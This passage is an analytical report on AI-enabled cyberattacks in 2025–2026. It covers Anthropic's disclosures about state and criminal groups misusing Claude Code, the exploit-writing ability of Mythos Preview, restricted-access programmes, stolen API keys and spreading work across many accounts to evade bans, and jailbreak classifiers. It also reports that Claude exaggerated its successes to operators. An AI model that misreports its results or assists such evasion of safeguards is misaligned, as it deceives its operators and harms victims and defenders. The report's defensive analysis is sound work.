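In a shorter public summary of the November report, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to break in and what to steal. Klein said that after Claude listed a target's systems, a person reviewed the list before Claude tested them. He therefore described the operation as the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic". The phrase "largely executed without human intervention at scale", from the report's summary, is easy to misread as a claim that nobody was in charge.

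Anthropic's public summary first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction matters because the full report treats the speed of the requests as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is still far too fast for someone typing instructions one by one, but a simple script can reach that speed too. The speed is therefore good evidence of automation, but much weaker evidence of how much judgment the model exercised.

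### The dispute

Security researchers criticised the November report as soon as it appeared. Anthropic had not published any *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Companies normally publish these when they uncover a hacking campaign. Other organisations can then look for them in their own networks, and independent researchers can use them to check the company's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. The technology news site The Stack reported a complaint from another specialist, who goes by djnn, that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". The Stack contrasted Anthropic with the security company Volexity, which had published indicators in October 2025 when it reported that another group, believed to have links to China, was using language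 models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This sharing can protect the recipients, but it does not help outside researchers test Anthropic's account, and the company did not name the victims either. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the entry in MITRE's public catalogue, cites the same single source for every technique it lists, so it does not independently confirm the account. It describes the group's connection to China only as likely.

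Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agreed on the facts. Its report stressed the ordinary tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods. The security professional Daniel Card pointed out that many organisations still fail to install updates or require decent passwords, and that attackers defeat them with simple scripts. On that view, AI changes little. Anthropic instead inferred that a method needing no special tools could spread fast. The company reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it was still disrupting cyber operations on its service that year.

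Both points can be true, because the badly protected organisations Card described were already easy to rob, but somebody had to spend time on each one. If one operator can now do the work of ten, more of these organisations are worth attacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude had given the group speed and scale, but asked whether that would be enough for hackers to prefer language models, despite their faults, to other kinds of automation.

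Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the autonomy itself. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked why the models should give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had a different experience. His question treats Anthropic's percentage as a success rate, which it was not. The group failed against most of its targets, and its operators got the same invented results that frustrate other users. Automation on this scale also had some precedent. CyberScoop noted that earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a publicly available OpenAI model.

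Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but thought the disclosure left out too much. She wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's figures only partly show how often people stepped in. Assessing speed and reliability would require a comparison with the same group working without Claude, or at least a record of its failures, and Anthropic published neither. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, acknowledged that people had monitored the agents' work but still considered the case the start of a new era in cyberattacks.

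Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Card called the report a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. The Stack recalled that Anthropic's head of security had overstated a model's abilities in 2024. He said it could identify complex security flaws in source code, but the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in the security head's example and the fix.

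Anthropic did have something to gain. Its report recommends Claude as a defence against the kind of attack that Claude had carried out, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But the company also admitted that a foreign state had used its product to break into government agencies, which made its safeguards look weak. LeCun had an interest as well, since Meta released open-weight models.

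Anthropic attributed the campaign to China, citing technical evidence from the network the group had used to hide itself, similarities with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and stopped work on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

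The security researcher known as the Grugq asked sarcastically why a Chinese group would use an American model that its American owner could watch, given China's supposed success in AI. Saade suggested that the group wanted people to notice, as a message to Washington. Graham said that the group used an American model because American models were the best available, and that this was the only reason Anthropic had been able to see it. Graham's explanation suits his case for chip controls, but it requires less guesswork than Saade's. It also fits the group's efforts to hide its location and spread its work over many accounts, which a group that wanted publicity had no obvious need to do.

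Anthropic's evidence is strongest on what the operators asked Claude to do, because the company had the usage logs. It could see much less of what happened inside the victims' networks, and some of that information came from Claude, which exaggerated its successes. Anthropic said it had validated the few intrusions it counted but did not explain how. There is therefore more doubt about the amount of damage and the exact degree of autonomy than about whether somebody used Claude Code to attack these organisations.

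### From release to first known attack

The two campaigns can be used to estimate how long attackers took to adopt a single tool. The estimate depends on whether one counts from the tool's preview or from its general release three months later. The espionage dates in the table allow for a gap of up to two weeks between the group's first confirmed attack activity and its detection.

| Campaign | First known use in attacks | Time since preview (24 February 2025) | Time since general release (22 May 2025) |
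|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, one criminal | June 2025 at the latest | About 4 months at most | Under 6 weeks |
| Espionage, Chinese state group | Around early September 2025 | About 6 months | About 3½ months |

The date for the extortion case comes from the November report, in which Anthropic said it had identified the activity in June. The true lag may have been shorter, because a campaign that lasted more than three months and ended in June would have begun by the end of March, within about five weeks of the preview. But in the August report, Anthropic referred to 17 organisations in "just the last month", so the attacks may have continued into the summer, and the campaign may have started as late as May. The attacker could also have begun without Claude Code and added it later.

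The six months include the time the state group took to build its framework. Anthropic did not say when that work began, so the group may have been experimenting with Claude Code long before its first confirmed attack. The extortionist could start much sooner because Claude Code already did most of what was needed, and a person could direct it from step to step.

The difference between four months and six is weak evidence that criminals generally adopt new tools faster than states, because there is only one case of each kind. The Chinese attacker in the Vietnamese case was already using Claude as an assistant in 2024. A careful intelligence service is also more likely to avoid detection, and only the other AI companies could have known at the time what attackers were doing with those companies' agents. The public learned of each campaign about two months after Anthropic identified it.

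Both attackers used Claude Code, so neither had to wait for an open-weight model to match its capabilities. The espionage group accepted the risk of sending its work through a foreign company's servers. It lost its accounts within weeks of the first confirmed attack, but by then it had broken into several organisations and apparently passed that access to other teams.

Tests at the time would have given little warning of these campaigns. When OpenAI reported its zero scores on cyber ranges in August 2025, the extortionist had already used Claude Code against real organisations. The comparison is loose because the models and the software around them were different. But both attackers stayed involved, choosing targets and redirecting the work, and a test of an unaided model leaves out that kind of help.

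## February to June 2026: a jump in capability and the decision to restrict access

In the 2025 campaigns, Claude mostly sped up attacks that skilled people already knew how to carry out. During the first half of 2026, models became able to find unknown flaws in well-tested software and write working exploits for them, which few people can do. The models' developers then had to decide who should be allowed to use them.

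### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In February, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the code of the Firefox browser. It found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, the first after twenty minutes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Exploiting the flaws was much harder. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits. Both worked only on a test system without some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which keeps a break-in through a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The researchers concluded that defenders had the advantage but thought it unlikely to last very long.

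It lasted about a month. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits when the company repeated the experiment. That test covered only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' scripts. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model combined four flaws in a browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

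The model's users did not need to be experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000, which an organised crime group could afford. Those runs turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

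Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, so other companies were likely to develop similar models even if they were not trying to build a hacking tool.

### Independent tests

AISI confirmed much of the jump. One of its cyber ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

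A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed the second.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend. The size of the gap is uncertain because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI could not yet tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

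The ranges still had no active defenders, and the models started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated the two skills that Anthropic's announcement had presented together. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

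The evidence of improvement at finding flaws was weaker. Companies found far more flaws after getting Mythos Preview, but they also spent far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the new model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI thought the main improvements in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious, both of which save reviewers a lot of time.

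Much of the ability to find flaws was therefore already commercially available before April. The ability to exploit them was scarcer and worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

### Two ways of restricting access

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, as well as $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

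Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, justified restricting access as a way to let defenders use the model to find and fix their own flaws before others had similar capabilities. It warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to developers less committed to safety.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can check new code before anyone uses it. They compare the models to *fuzzers*, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of software security. The researchers worry more about the transition, when old flaws are still widespread and attackers might also get the models.

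Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after the announcement and did nearly as well in AISI's first comparison. Epoch AI later pointed out that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Anthropic's estimate still looks too long, but GPT-5.5 had not closed the gap in two weeks.

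OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone but restricted what most people could do with it. Its programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, had begun in February. Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that users could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID. By 7 May OpenAI offered three levels of access, which it describes in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

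| Model | Who could use it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Defenders vetted by OpenAI | Most defensive work, including finding flaws and analysing malware, but not attacks on other people's systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, under stricter checks | Authorised test attacks as well |
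| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing participants | Finding flaws and testing the participants' own defences |

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests. The public therefore already had access to a model of similar capability, and OpenAI relied on its safeguards to stop misuse. This could reach many more defenders, including small companies that would never have been invited into Glasswing. It also meant that anyone with a good enough jailbreak could use the capability from an ordinary account, whereas an outsider who wanted Mythos Preview had to get into a restricted programme.

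The two approaches later converged. In October, Anthropic began accepting applications from security professionals for three levels of access to its most capable models, and it moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

### What defenders found

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. These totals come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, and outsiders could not check most of the findings because the details were still secret.

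Mozilla published much more, reporting that it fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026. It usually fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, so April's total roughly equaled that of the previous 14 months combined.

Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the April fixes, all released in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high-severity. Outside researchers reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models, and older methods such as fuzzing.

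The increase from the 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 found in February to those 271 reflects changes in both the model and the software around it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the two equal credit. The software, which Mozilla's engineers built, let a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw to weed out false reports, and it worked on many files at once. Mozilla had already found serious flaws this way with Opus 4.6. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes and the system behind them.

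Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues optimistically that this advantage shrinks if a model makes every flaw easy to find, and that "the defects are finite". Mozilla said it had seen no type of flaw that people could find and Mythos Preview could not, and none that was beyond an elite human researcher.

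Firefox is close to the best case for this argument. Mozilla has a dedicated security team and could put other work aside, whereas many other programs depend on a few volunteers. Mozilla also delivers updates directly to its users. It had spent years adding layers of protection, so one flaw is seldom enough to take over the browser. Its engineers watched Mythos Preview repeatedly try a kind of sandbox escape that an earlier redesign had made impossible.

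### From a found flaw to a protected user

In Anthropic's own search of open-source software, Mythos Preview reported possible vulnerabilities faster than people could check them. It examined more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the high or critical ones. Of those, about 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as high or critical.

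Someone then had to write a report for each flaw, and the software's maintainers had to develop a fix. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) cites the company's totals for all severity levels, which were 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 known fixes, or about 6%.

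This was partly because the reports were recent. Software makers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and some may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, notably by worthless AI-written reports from other people, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

The patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation, can be long. The cryptography library wolfSSL, in which Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that identify websites, runs on billions of devices. Once the library is fixed, device makers still have to put the new version into their products and get their customers to update them. Meanwhile, models were getting better at turning published fixes into exploits.

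A programme like Glasswing reduces risk only once users install the fixes. Each repaired zero-day becomes an N-day for everyone who has not updated, and more fixes give administrators more to test and install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual number of patches. Leaving the flaws alone would not have been safer, since an attacker with a similar model could find them too. But the number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of how much protection the head start gave.

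### Access without permission

Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). They had reportedly been using the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks.

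Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that a company spokesperson said the breach had stayed within the supplier's systems and had not affected Anthropic's own.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He estimated that thousands of people at the participating companies could use the model, and said every new participant made a leak more likely. He also thought China must already have access, but the only evidence he offered was that a chat group had gained access.

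The group had gained access to a hosted model but had not copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. But if Bloomberg's account is right, there was no delay between the announcement and the first unauthorised access. A determined intelligence service has better means of recruiting or impersonating a contractor than a chat group does.

### The sellers' interest

Restricting a model also advertises it. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic withheld the data needed to check its results.

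The partners also stood to gain, because several of them sell security products and for a time had a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic would charge participants $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

Schneier's doubt about finding flaws is reasonable, given the results from curl and Epoch AI's review. It does less to weaken the case for restriction, because that case rested mainly on the ability to write exploits, and a government institute and several outside benchmarks support Anthropic's claims about that ability. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason for secrecy, since over 99% of the flaws were unpatched in April. For some of them, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints that would later prove what Anthropic had known without revealing it at the time. Simon Willison,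 who does not work for Anthropic, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). The evidence suggests that the restriction was justified and that Anthropic also profited from it.

### June: a wider release and a government order

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. In early June it released Fable 5, a limited version of its new Mythos 5 model, to everyone, but kept Mythos 5 restricted. The company said that testers, including AISI and the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards and had found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

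On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed the concern was about a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 100 security specialists asked the government to withdraw the order, arguing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and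 exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Officials had reasons to take the models seriously. One official told reporters that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner said the model had broken into almost all of those systems within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency declined to comment.

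About two weeks after the order, Anthropic began restoring Mythos to selected organisations with the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The episode showed that defenders who rely on a closed model can lose it overnight for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

The Five Eyes agencies issued their warning of a timeline of months, not years, on 22 June, while the two models were still switched off. The heads of six cybersecurity agencies signed it. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for, and told organisations to use AI in their own defence. Most of their other advice was familiar: connect fewer systems to the internet, install updates faster, replace software that no longer receives updates, limit who can log in, and practise responding to a break-in. NSA's *Five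 Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) contains no figures and does not define what would have to happen within those months, so whether the warning had been right was still open to argument in the autumn.

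## Up to August 2026: how attackers gained and used access to closed models

The attackers Anthropic caught used models that were available to any customer, while governments and companies argued over who should have access to Mythos. Some attackers opened their own accounts, and others used access stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic described their activity in two publications, a statistical study in June 2026 and a collection of cases in September.

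### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample excludes accounts with too little detail to match the activity to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, as well as attackers Anthropic never noticed, so the percentages describe the cases the company understood best.

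Of the accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Almost as many asked it for help disguising malicious files, and more than half used it to collect data from computers they had broken into. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread through a network. The NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would give almost no help with spreading therefore fits this sample better than it fits the widely reported campaigns of 2025.

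Usage shifted a little in the second six months of the year. Attackers asked less often for help with building tools (down 12%) and phishing (down 8.6%), and more often for help with listing the accounts on a system (up 8.9%) and copying data out automatically (up 6.2%). The last two kinds of request suggest that they were already inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They did not multiply the three because a single zero would make the total zero, and someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would appear harmless. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the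 period to 56.1% in the second.

Better detection may explain part of that rise, as the study acknowledges. If Anthropic got better at spotting people inside victims' networks, it would ban more of them even if their number had not grown. Guru and colleagues also conclude that more attackers are using AI. That may well be true, but a selected group of banned accounts cannot show it.

The study's finding that the number of techniques an account uses is a weak indicator of its risk is better supported. Across the sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the count accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group of September 2025, received the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Analysts used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of skill or money, since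 an attacker had to learn each one or hire somebody who knew it, but an attacker can now ask a model for the knowledge he lacks. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation.

Assessed technical skill was little better as a guide, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. GTG-1002 stood out for the software it had built to link the steps of an attack. Among individual techniques, spreading through a network was the clearest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, though some of this difference may arise because the score counts potential impact.

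Four-fifths of the attackers misused Claude Code, an agent that had been in limited preview for only a few days when the study period began. Attackers who used only the chat window scored about the same as those who used the agent, so by early 2026 using an agent was no longer a sign of an unusual attacker.

### Four campaigns

Anthropic released its next collection of cases on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The collection covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warned that these were the most notable cases, not typical ones. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

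A Russian-speaking operator, GTG-20006, spied mainly on Ukraine and its European supporters. Anthropic considered its evidence about the operator consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and drone manufacturers. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations, including some that appeared only in the operator's plans or scouting, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit that many.

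In confirmed thefts, the operator took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The operator also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach guests with connections to Ukraine.

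The operator used Claude at every stage, from scouting targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products had started to detect the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. Previously, attackers had to spend time rebuilding their tools after a new detection. Anthropic argued that such automation shifts the burden back onto defenders, but said capable attackers can do this "at least in theory". The operator still made each targeting decision and otherwise mostly refined the agents' instructions.

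Criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, were much less selective. Anthropic tracked several of them as GTG-50014. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another break-in, attackers went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

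GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha. Two members were undergraduates in computing and communications. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for an offensive hacking job. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not attribute it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about fifty organisations worldwide. It copied student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

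The group also had Claude search for new vulnerabilities around the clock, including when its members were away. One automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many of these were real, but in a separate effort the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. It did this with generally available models, which fits Epoch AI's view that models on sale before Mythos already had much of the ability to find flaws.

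In the fourth campaign, in the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, acting alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole data including donor and membership records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. The hacktivist also used Claude to build a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, and put it on the dark web so that anyone could look up members of the targeted movement by name.

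In these cases, as in 2025, people decided whom to attack and what to do with the proceeds. More AI autonomy did not always mean more damage. Anthropic noted that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that no operation depended on an entirely new kind of technique.

The four campaigns are better evidence that attacks need fewer people than they are for Anthropic's broader conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian operator had a custom toolkit that included phone exploits, the students had relevant training, and the hacktivist had built a scanning tool for the campaign. The ShinyHunters affiliates are the strongest support for the broader conclusion, because they often seem to have relied on the model to make sense of systems they did not understand. Anthropic's statement that such campaigns would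 have needed many skilled people a year earlier is a judgment, since nobody can observe the same attackers working without AI.

### Stolen keys and resold access

A program that uses a hosted model identifies itself with an *API key*, a secret string of characters that works like a password. The model's developer bills whoever owns the key. Companies often accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, where criminals constantly search for them. Criminals also steal keys from the computers and cloud systems they break into.

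A thief can sell a key to a broker, who supplies resellers of cheap access to AI models. The resellers use each key until it stops working and then switch to another. Some of their customers may only want a discount, but attackers use the same market. According to Anthropic, an attacker with a stolen key can sell it or run models at somebody else's expense, and the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

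The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on stolen keys for a month, switching among them so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

State-linked groups also use multiple accounts to hide their activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes two groups with links to China. One tried to automate the opening and cancelling of paid accounts, and the other pooled accounts from several AI companies. Such groups can keep costs down by using free trials, and they can still use the models if they lose individual accounts.

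Buyers in this market cannot be sure what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, so some buyers of "frontier" access got something worse. The group also stole customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. Similarly, some people paid for WormGPT and never received it.

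This makes account bans less effective. A banned attacker normally loses the account and its history, and has to open another. An attacker with a supply of other companies' keys can switch to the next key, while the ban stops the software of the legitimate company that owns the blocked one. The developer's identity checks do not help either, because that company did pass them.

Spreading requests over many accounts also hides patterns that would stand out in one. The Next Web reported that in one distillation campaign, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which looks like light ordinary use. To find such a network, the developer has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or internet addresses.

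A classifier that reads each request is less vulnerable to this, since malicious code looks the same whoever owns the account. The exception is a key stolen from a vetted security company, because OpenAI and Anthropic let such customers do things they block for everyone else. A criminal with that key could gain those permissions as well as free use of the model. Anthropic reported that attackers were already trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

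### The attempt on an unreleased model

One of these attackers, GTG-50020, was a Russian-speaking criminal or criminal group (Anthropic does not say which) that had previously targeted hotel-booking and financial companies. In one of those break-ins, GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes of data and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The attacker then got into an AI vendor's automated testing environment and took keys to several companies' models. A follow-on campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

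He said he wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reported that he tried more than a dozen ways to reach it and that all of them failed. Bloomberg reported that the chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The public record contains only one reported success and one reported failure, which is too few to estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

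Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos-class models, which appeared in the September cases only in one distillation campaign. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Fable 5 was available to the public for three days in June and then for two months before the reporting period ended. In 2025, Anthropic published each of its two big cases about two months after identifying it, so a campaign that began in August could easily have come too late for the report. Attackers also had less reason to struggle with Fable's safeguards while older models met their needs.

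### How well the safeguards hold

The dispute over Fable 5 ended on 30 June, when the American government lifted its order. Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day with a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

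The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic knew about and trained the classifier to stop. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Researchers had still found no broad jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones and thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

In a later post, Anthropic explained what the classifiers are supposed to do with different kinds of request:

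| Type of request | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk but also used by defenders | Test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk but possibly useful to attackers | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
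| Benign | Secure programming, installing updates, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers is therefore more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous. The new classifier also interrupts legitimate users' ordinary programming and debugging more often. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

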